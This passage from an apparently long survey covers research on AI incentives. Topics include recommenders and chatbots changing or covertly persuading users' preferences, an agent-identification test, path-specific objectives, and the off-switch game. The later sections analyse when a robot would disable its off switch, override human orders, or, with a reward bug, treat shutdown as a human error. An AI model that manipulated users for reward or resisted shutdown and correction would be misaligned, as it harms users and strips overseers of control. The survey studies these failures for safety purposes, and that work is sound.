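|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, by his preferences at that step | Converted and kept that way | Pays the system to make him easier to please |
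| Final reward | Every step, by his preferences at the end | Converted, even at a horizon of one | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Every step, by his preferences at the start | Left alone, or kept altered if he starts that way | Locks in the starting point, and can make him miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, by the preferences he would probably have had without the system | Left alone | Gives up on helping him improve on that course, and can still influence him |
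| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that don't alter how his preferences develop | Left alone | Rules out good influence too, and often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current step only, by his current preferences | Left alone, or kept altered if he starts that way | Still permits instant influence, and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick, and the system can still move him away from it |
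| ParetoUD | Policies that every possible version of him rates at least as highly as inaction | Left alone | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Some of these resemble designs from the grid. Natural shifts reward is close to the counterfactual agent, because both rely on what would have happened under a harmless policy. A variant of initial reward that replans at each step using the person's current preferences is essentially the current-RF agent that ignores changes. That agent would stop converting Bob if he returned to his earlier preferences, but if his preferences were still altered, it would act to keep them that way.

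ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π by the preferences θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This still leaves room for useful influence when the versions agree. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. With Bob, his original self vetoes everything except inaction.

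Carroll and colleagues also say that a policy influences a person if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of the different ways their cognitive state could develop. This definition counts side effects, unlike the control incentives that Everitt and colleagues read off their diagrams. However, it isn't clear what doing nothing means for a recommender, which has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. A different default could change whether the same system counts as influencing a person.

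### Looking fewer steps ahead

Under real-time reward, a system that looks only one or two steps ahead has no reason to change Bob's original preferences. Krueger and colleagues argued in 2020 for keeping systems short-sighted for similar reasons. But Chen had suggested in 2019, based on work on YouTube, that a longer horizon can remove some incentives to influence users. Both can be right, because the horizon affects influence in several ways.

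A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the system looks ahead. It also discourages influence that lowers reward before raising it, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon can have the opposite effect in a simple class of models, where the person has two possible cognitive states, every transition is deterministic and the change is irreversible. If changing the person allows a higher long-run average reward than the system could get otherwise, a system that maximises real-time reward will change them once its horizon is long enough. The initial loss of reward happens only once, so over enough steps it hardly affects the average.

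But a short horizon can also leave out later harm. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next click will serve it, whereas one with a longer horizon has an incentive not to. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons. However, a system with a longer horizon may also learn to get users addicted, which takes more than one step.

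Influencing a user is sometimes the better plan only at intermediate horizons. In one example, changing a person takes two steps, each with a reward of −10. The steps after that give rewards of 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone gives 1 per step. Changing the person yields more total reward only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested the system only at 5 and 20 steps would miss the problem.

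A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016, YouTube picked each video to maximise the predicted viewing time for the whole session. The system learned these predictions from how long sessions lasted, which also depended on its later recommendations. Each round of retraining therefore worked like a step of reinforcement learning on the whole session, even though the system looked short-sighted because it compared only candidates for the next video. Carroll and colleagues show that this process converges on the best long-run policy if the predictions become accurate enough, though they expect that accuracy to be difficult to reach with real users, whose behavior keeps changing.

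Shortening the horizon does not help Bob if his preferences have already changed. He now wants the content, so even a system that plans only one step ahead will show it to him.

### Whose preferences count

Treating θ as part of the state does not avoid the problem. It lets an ordinary MDP model every change in Bob, but the designer must still choose a reward function over the enlarged state. When the system first shows Bob the content, that function could use original Bob's −100 or altered Bob's 100. Scoring each step by the current θ would be real-time reward again.

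Carroll and colleagues also prove that for any way of scoring whole histories, some ordinary MDP with the history included in its state has the same optimal policies. An MDP can therefore express any decision the designer makes about whose preferences count.

In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The model is identical to Bob's, yet many people would side with original Bob and with energised Diana, so no rule based only on the model can match both judgments.

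Someone who thinks the trainer should respect tired Diana's wishes will not find this troubling. Others might say the model leaves out the relevant difference, which is that Bob has acquired false beliefs and Diana hasn't. A designer could then score everything by what the person would want if their beliefs were correct. That seems right to try in Bob's case, but beliefs are difficult to separate from preferences. It also doesn't determine which of Diana's conflicting wishes to follow. Carroll and colleagues assume the designer already knows every possible reward function and how each action changes the person, so better data alone wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

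Maximizing real-time reward can even favor influencing a person when every version of that person would prefer to be left alone. Suppose a person originally gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and after being influenced gives them 25 and 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the altered version rates both options higher. Adding these ratings together only makes sense if a 20 from one version means the same as a 20 from the other, and economists and philosophers have disputed such comparisons since at least the 1950s.

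### Slow influence on real people

Bob changes completely after a single exposure. Real people seem much harder to move, at least when the persuasion is covert. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered eight-week field experiment. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

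Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasion found in studies has not appeared in the real world.

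The large effect of the open conversation fits other evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because it could quickly produce more information. A chatbot that must wait for the topic to come up and then be discreet presumably conveys far less information.

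In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to Bob's. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model, which argued either for it or against it. The model could substantially raise their belief as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it, so a system that learned from those ratings would have been rewarded for misleading people. Later corrections reversed the effect, so the participants weren't stuck with their new beliefs in the way altered Bob is.

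To see how a weak effect changes the incentive, suppose that each exposure converts Bob only with probability p, and that he then stays converted while the system keeps showing him the content. An attempt costs 110, the difference between −100 and 10. If it works, the system gains 90 in every remaining step. Trying is worthwhile when

p × 90 × (H − 1) > 110

This gives three steps with p = 1, as before, and 124 steps with p = 0.01. If each step lasted eight weeks, 124 steps would take about 19 years, and few systems plan that far ahead.

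However, the penalty of 110 assumes that Bob objects strongly to every attempt. He can't object to persuasion he doesn't notice, and a recommender's reward reflects only how he reacts. If the penalty for a covert attempt is 1 instead of 110, three steps are enough again, even with p = 0.01. So the small effect in the experiment is reassuring about how far covert persuasion moves people in two months, but less reassuring about whether a system would have a reason to try it.

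The experiment also tested only one way of arguing about one policy, whereas a recommender trained on clicks can try many kinds of content on many people and keep whatever gets clicks. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies this way. The average effect could be small even if a few people are much easier to influence, and chatbots trained on users' approval can learn to target such people.

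## Testing whether a user counts as an agent

Bob, the user in Carroll and colleagues' main example, is part of the environment only because the modellers chose to treat him that way. Kenton and colleagues propose a way to test whether a real person counts as an agent. By their definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different consequences. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

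### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

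Going right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and going left gets it the rest of the time.

| Slip rule (p) | Cheese location (q) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows about these changes will go left in the second and third rows, but a clockwork mouse that always turns right won't.

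To capture this difference, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable, which sets how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for the position, X̃, is the slip rule p. The mechanism for the utility, Ũ, is the cheese location q, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes X, while changing the ice for every trial changes X̃, and the mouse can learn about this second change and adapt.

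The test then has three steps:

1. Change one variable while holding all but one of the others fixed, and draw an arrow if the remaining one responds. Doing this for every pair gives D → X → U, as well as arrows from X̃ and Ũ to D̃, because the mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese. The result is a mechanised causal graph.
2. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. The arrow from Ũ survives this check because nothing comes after U. It disappears if the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, so the mouse was adapting because of the consequences.
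3. Label the variables. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes both checks, which makes U a utility and D a decision. X is a chance variable. If there are several decisions and utilities, those that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

This produces a game graph, which is a causal influence diagram that can have more than one agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the graph is correct under five assumptions. Two of these are hard to satisfy when the agents are people: every agent must play a best response in every situation, and the experimenter must be able to set any mechanism, with the agents' knowledge.

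### People, thermostats and frozen policies

People usually pass the test because they adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and an experimenter can tell them about the change. The user who receives suggestions from an assistant passes if she starts declining them when their quality falls, and fails if she keeps clicking "accept" out of habit. The same person might do both on different days or with different software. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others.

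A person who passes the test can still be manipulated, because the test is about what she would do if she knew about the manipulation. In Velez and colleagues' covert persuasion experiment, a participant who would have stopped using the chatbot if she had known it was trying to persuade her is an agent by this definition. But as long as she didn't know, she responded to the chatbot as any other part of its environment would. A designer could therefore correctly classify her as an agent and still train a system that gains by keeping her uninformed.

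Whether a thermostat or a trained policy counts as an agent depends on what the modeller includes in the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. Had its designers known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Most reinforcement learning policies also stay the same after training unless someone retrains them. The training process is therefore an agent by this definition, but the frozen policy generally isn't.

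A language model is a less clear case. Its weights may be frozen, but it may still act differently when told in a prompt that its actions now have different effects. Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking experiments on o3 resembled this test, but they changed the model's beliefs by further training, so they tested more than the frozen model.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition for what it calls functional agency, but adds explicit conditions, including that the system can represent how its actions relate to outcomes. This condition is stricter than a purely behavioral test, because a modeller would need to know something about how the system works inside.

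### A recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks

Kenton and colleagues use their method to re-examine a recommender that looked safe on an ordinary diagram. A recommender rewarded for clicks can have an incentive to change its users' opinions, because the posts it shows affect their opinions, which affect their clicks. For example, posts that stir up strong emotions might make users' clicks easier to predict. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. The posts still influence users, but their new opinions no longer affect the reward, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that the recommender has no incentive to control those opinions.

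Kenton, Everitt and colleagues reply that this depends on how the designer obtains the predictions. Designers usually fit such a model to the behavior of past users, who had already reacted to the posts they saw.

Suppose the recommender picks two posts for each session. Users click on an ordinary post 30% of the time. They click on an outrage post 20% of the time, or 50% if they have just seen another one, because it made them angrier. A model that fits past sessions well will predict 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 clicks for two outrage posts, 0.6 for two ordinary ones and 0.5 for one of each. The recommender therefore shows two outrage posts. If the first outrage post didn't make users angrier, the model would predict only 0.4 clicks for two outrage posts, and the recommender would show ordinary ones.

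The recommender's policy responds to how its posts change people, so by Kenton and colleagues' standard the recommender influences them in a goal-directed way. This is true even though the recommender never observes this user's new opinions and its reward never depends on them.

The mechanised graph contains the missing connection, H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃, where H₂ is the user's opinion after she sees the posts. How people change (H̃₂) affects the past data and therefore the rule for predicting clicks (Ũ), which affects the recommender's policy (D̃). YouTube's 2016 system had a similar connection, because it learned to predict viewing time from sessions that its recommendations had shaped.

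Everitt and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. They say that the model must predict what the original user would click, and suggest training it on posts that users see individually. In the example, this model would predict 0.4 clicks for two outrage posts regardless of how the first affects the user, so the recommender would choose ordinary posts. The safety claim holds for this version but not for the usual one, although both have the same ordinary diagram.

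Kenton and colleagues conclude that an ordinary diagram is a reliable guide to incentives only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. This condition seriously limits the use of ordinary diagrams for AI systems that learn from people. A reward model trained on human ratings, for example, seems to violate it, because how people react to an AI's outputs affects the ratings and therefore the reward.

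### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop the safe version into a general method. They call part of the state delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. If Z is the delicate state, a is the action under consideration and ā is some default action, the agent maximises

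U(a, Z_ā)

This is the utility the agent would get if it took action a but the delicate state developed as it would have after ā. The action's other effects still count. A recommender with this utility is rewarded for choosing posts that suit the user, but not for changing her so that she clicks more.

The designer can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how the delicate state tends to change naturally, or by holding that state at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs fit this scheme. Current-RF optimisation and a frozen model of the user both use the current value, while the counterfactual agent from the rocks-and-diamonds grid uses a trusted policy.

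In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is standing in the short way, and the agent can push her into a river. A standard agent pushes her. An agent whose objective holds her position fixed gains nothing by pushing her, so it takes the long way. If she ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way.

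This agent has no reason to push her deliberately or to be careful near her. Farquhar and colleagues also consider a version that acts at random 10% of the time. This version sometimes knocks her in by accident and then collects the 10.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation where users become more interested in the topics they see. All three ways of estimating Z_ā reduced the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender makes the drift worse by showing people the same topics more often. A recommender could also radicalise a user without any incentive to do so, if the posts she finds most interesting happen to have that effect.

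*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds that removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little if another serves as a proxy for it. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change a user's politics might still have an incentive to change which accounts she follows, and her politics might change with them.

It is also difficult to estimate what a user would have done with different opinions. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, redraws the recommender so that its reward is "hypothetical clicks", the clicks a user would give if she had seen posts that didn't change her opinions. This makes the safe reading explicit, but no one can observe such clicks, because real clicks depend on real opinions. Experiments can't determine them without further assumptions. Carey suggests using Carroll and others' 2022 method for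 inferring users' preferences, but that requires a lot of data about each user and, as in the grid, a good enough human model.

### Missing and merged agents

A diagram can also mislead if the modeller leaves out an agent. In actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each available action and an actor uses these estimates to choose one. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest estimate, and the critic's goal is to make its estimate for the chosen action match the actual reward.

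Suppose a diagram of an actor-critic system treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the environment. The critic's estimates affect its accuracy, but no path between the two runs through the state of the world, so the system seems to have no incentive to influence the world. Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt such diagrams. But the actor and critic together pursue reward, even though neither does so alone. If action 1 earns 5 and action 2 earns 2, the critic learns these values and the actor learns to choose action 1. If the rewards are swapped, the critic's estimates change, and then the actor's choice does too.

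Kenton and colleagues' method identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, because each one's rule adapts. A diagram of a single decision doesn't show the critic's influence, because it runs from the critic's rule to the actor's rule. A simpler diagram that treats the pair as one agent also gives the right answer.

A person could be the one who acts on a system's predictions. Suppose a news site trains software to predict clicks on headlines as accurately as possible, and its editors always choose the headline with the highest prediction. If a formal model treats the editors as part of the environment, the software seems to have no incentive to influence readers. But if readers start to respond to sensational headlines, the predictions change, and so do the editors' choices. The software and the editors together steer what people read, and a safety review of the software alone could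 miss this.

The method also sometimes miscounts agents. It groups decisions by the utilities they serve, so it merges the human and the AI into one agent in an assistance game, where they share a utility. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is still right in this case and hope to fix the grouping, perhaps by using what each player remembers. For now, the method can establish that the human adapts, but not that she is a separate agent from the AI.

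The method can also miss an agent whose decision affects only someone else's payoff. A user who rates an assistant may be such an agent. If her rating changes the assistant's reward but not the help she has already received, the method treats the rating as a chance variable. But she might rate harshly to get better help next time. Kenton and colleagues' assumptions exclude such strategies, although they are natural for anyone who knows that an AI is learning from their feedback.

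### Judging from behavior alone

Experiments on people can be expensive or unethical, so a way to identify agents by observation alone would be useful. In 2018, Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed that a system is an agent if assuming that it pursues a goal allows a shorter description of its behavior. Kenton and colleagues object that a single choice between two options is already too short to compress, and that the definition may count the rock in the pipe as an agent because it considers only what a system actually does.

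The second objection seems decisive for the user who receives suggestions. As long as most suggestions are good, a user who weighs the odds that each one is good and a user who clicks out of habit will both accept everything, so no analysis of those clicks can tell them apart.

Observation is more useful for measuring degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that Kenton and colleagues' method gives only a yes or no, and that someone has to label the mechanisms by hand. Their own measure is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does:

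score = average log-probability of its choices under the best-fitting goal-based model − log(1 / number of options)

In the simplest case, the goal-based model is Boltzmann-rational, with the error rate that fits best. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

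A frozen policy that always reaches the cheese would also get the maximum, although it fails the causal test. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese would get the maximum too, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. A designer could use this score to measure how consistently a user acts on her preferences, but would still need an experiment to predict how the user will respond to a change.

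### Choosing the variables

The result of the causal test also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller omits the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller omits whether it reads correctly. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable.

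The choice of variables carries more risk when they describe a user. If a model leaves out what an agent values, the method labels the nearest causes of it as utilities instead. A video site that records viewing time but not whether people were glad they watched could therefore conclude that its users want more viewing time. This conclusion would suit the site's interests, and the site would have no recorded data to contradict it.

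Recent work has mostly developed this objection instead of refining the test. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every judgement about agency depends on arbitrary choices, including where the system ends and which changes in behavior count as adaptation. One could describe even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° as having the goal of doing so. The paper suggests that one might choose between such descriptions by how well they predict or explain, but leaves this for later work.

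Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their criticism concerns models with one agent. If two mice compete for cheese and one moves away from it, the other can't tell whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, and computing best responses quickly becomes intractable as the number of decisions grows. Kenton and colleagues allow several agents but assume that their model has a unique solution, although games often have several equilibria. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that accounts like theirs describe agents only from the outside and leave out how a system initiates its actions.

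These objections are strong against the idea that a user simply is or isn't an agent. They matter less to a designer who wants to know whether a user would decline more suggestions if she learned that their quality had fallen, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the designer calls the user an agent.

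## The off-switch game: the human as a player with the same goal

An assistance game assumes that the user is an agent who shares a reward function with the AI, and that only she knows what it is. This gives the AI reasons to watch her, learn from her and let her switch it off, so the designer doesn't have to program in those behaviors separately. The main dispute is whether the AI still has those reasons when its model of her is wrong.

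### A goal that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game between a human H and a robot R as

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the two players' possible actions. T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the current state s and both players' actions. Θ is the set of possible goals, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward when the goal is θ. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and goal, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

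The game starts with a state and a goal θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. Both receive the same reward.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from her behavior, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using it to build an assistant. First, a robot that adopted the goal it inferred from someone's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of maximizing her reward, so that it makes the coffee for her. Second, the method assumes she acts as if no one were watching. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. If she knew the robot was learning, she might show it where she keeps the spare supplies and what to do if the pot stays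 on the heat too long.

Fern and colleagues had already proposed a model in 2014 in which an assistant infers a person's hidden goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment. A human modelled that way can reveal her goal but has no reason to teach it, because her choices don't take the assistant into account.

### Demonstrations that teach

In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot at first treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

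Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumes she acts as if alone will conclude from two staples that θ could be anything below 0.5. It will make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

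Her best response to this robot is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). A robot that knows this should interpret one of each as a sign that she is close to indifferent, rather than exactly indifferent. It still makes 50 of each, so the two policies are best responses to each other.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learns from a demonstration on a grid where some areas are worth more than others. A simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher also visited the other good area. Over 500 randomly chosen goals, the robot did better on every measure after the teacher's demonstrations. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a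 faster way to solve these games and saw that in larger ones, too, the human gets more of what she wants when she teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

These solutions come from treating the human and robot as a single planner solving a POMDP, as if they had agreed on their policies beforehand, which real users and robots have not done. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a variant in which the human is still learning which option is best and uses her choices purely as a code. This code can be optimal, but it can also do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes her choices differently from how she encoded them.

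### How the reward depends on the human

In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues compare assistance games with reward modelling by drawing both as causal influence diagrams. The diagrams look alike if one treats the human's actions as the feedback data, but the arrows differ.

| | Reward modelling | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| From her goal to the reward | Through her feedback and the model trained on it | Directly |
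| What her actions or feedback affect | The reward | The next state of the world |
| What the AI sees | Its reward | Her actions, but never the reward |

In the earlier example, a customer gives a support chat five stars and then never gets her refund. With reward modelling, the reward is based on the stars, so the chatbot gains by misleading her into giving five. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether she got what she wanted, so the chatbot, like the direct learner in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, gains nothing directly by misleading her.

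The AI can still have an incentive to influence what the human does. Her actions change the state, and the state affects the reward, so the diagram contains a path from the AI's action through hers to the reward. For example, an assistant might hide a button that it expects her to press by mistake. She might be grateful for this or object to it. If she objects, the assistant has manipulated her for the sake of her own goal.

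The game also assumes that her goal, θ, never changes, so an assistant can't gain by giving her tastes that are easier to satisfy. The design itself doesn't keep her goal fixed. The definition doesn't cover a user like Bob, whose preferences depend on what the system shows him.

Another difficulty is that designers cannot train a system directly on a reward it never observes. They have to build in a way to infer the human's goal from her behavior, or find some other signal to train on. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that assistance games were primarily an analytical tool. Hadfield-Menell thought that building current systems as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough.

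### When to leave the off switch alone

Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since, as Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot in an assistance game would not disable its off switch.

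The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once, which bypasses her, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or presses the switch. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot | She allows the action | She presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
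| Proposes and waits | U | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Since waiting has the highest expected value, the robot has an incentive to keep her able to press the switch.

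Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is a version of the standard decision-theory result that free information never has negative expected value. Neth (2025) objects in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

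The result disappears if the designer treats the human as part of the environment in the simplest way, by assuming that she allows the action with a fixed probability p, regardless of the action's value. Waiting is then worth 2.8p, which is never more than the 2.8 from acting at once. In this model, her pressing the switch stops the robot but gives it no information about the action's value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the model must let the human choose according to U, the action's worth to her. This doesn't strictly require a second player. A designer could write "she allows the action if U is positive" into a one-agent model in which U is hidden, and the robot would still wait because her decision carries information about U.

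Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

This falls below 2.8 once e exceeds about 0.35. A robot that expects her to be wrong more often than that will bypass her.

It tolerates fewer errors as it becomes more certain. The next table changes only the probability that the action is good.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot acts |
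|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.80 | 6.00 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0% |

In the last row, the robot gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect human, and any chance of human error makes it act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

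Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's gain from her choices depending on U, and it shrinks towards zero as the robot's uncertainty does. The second term is the loss from waiting if she overruled the robot at random.

Sometimes the robot should not wait for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't protect the off switch by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions to propose. In the researchers' simulations, the human got the most value when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more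 when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds an earlier stage in which the human communicates her preferences and the robot estimates their strength. The pattern is similar. The robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

### Errors in the robot's model

All of this assumes that the robot reasons correctly about what the human might want and how she behaves. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when this assumption fails. In the paper's model, the human gives a series of orders and the robot decides whether to follow each one.

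When the robot's model is correct, disobeying some orders helps the human. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot follows every order only if she never makes mistakes. Otherwise, it learns what she wants from her orders and overrides the ones that look like errors. It does at least as well as a robot that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

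A robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about will override good orders as well as bad ones. Suppose the user of a delivery robot cares about noise, but the robot considers only speed and cost. When she tells it to take a quiet road that is slow and expensive, it can only conclude that she has made a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that were missing features the human cared about disobeyed too much, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features instead of too few.

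A wrong estimate of how often the human makes mistakes can do less damage. A robot that acts on whichever goal makes her orders most likely will take the same actions whatever error rate it assumes, provided her errors follow the Boltzmann-rational model. The theoretically optimal robot's actions can change with the assumed error rate, because it combines her orders with its prior beliefs and uses that rate to weight the orders.

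Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders even when it would have chosen differently. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence about the human's goal. A robot with the right features will nearly always agree with a single order, because some goal in its model would justify that order. If the robot often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

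This check does not catch every error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot whose reward function contains a programming mistake. In the off-switch example, a sign error might turn the −8 into +8. The robot would then be certain that the action was good and would treat any press of the switch as a mistake by the human.

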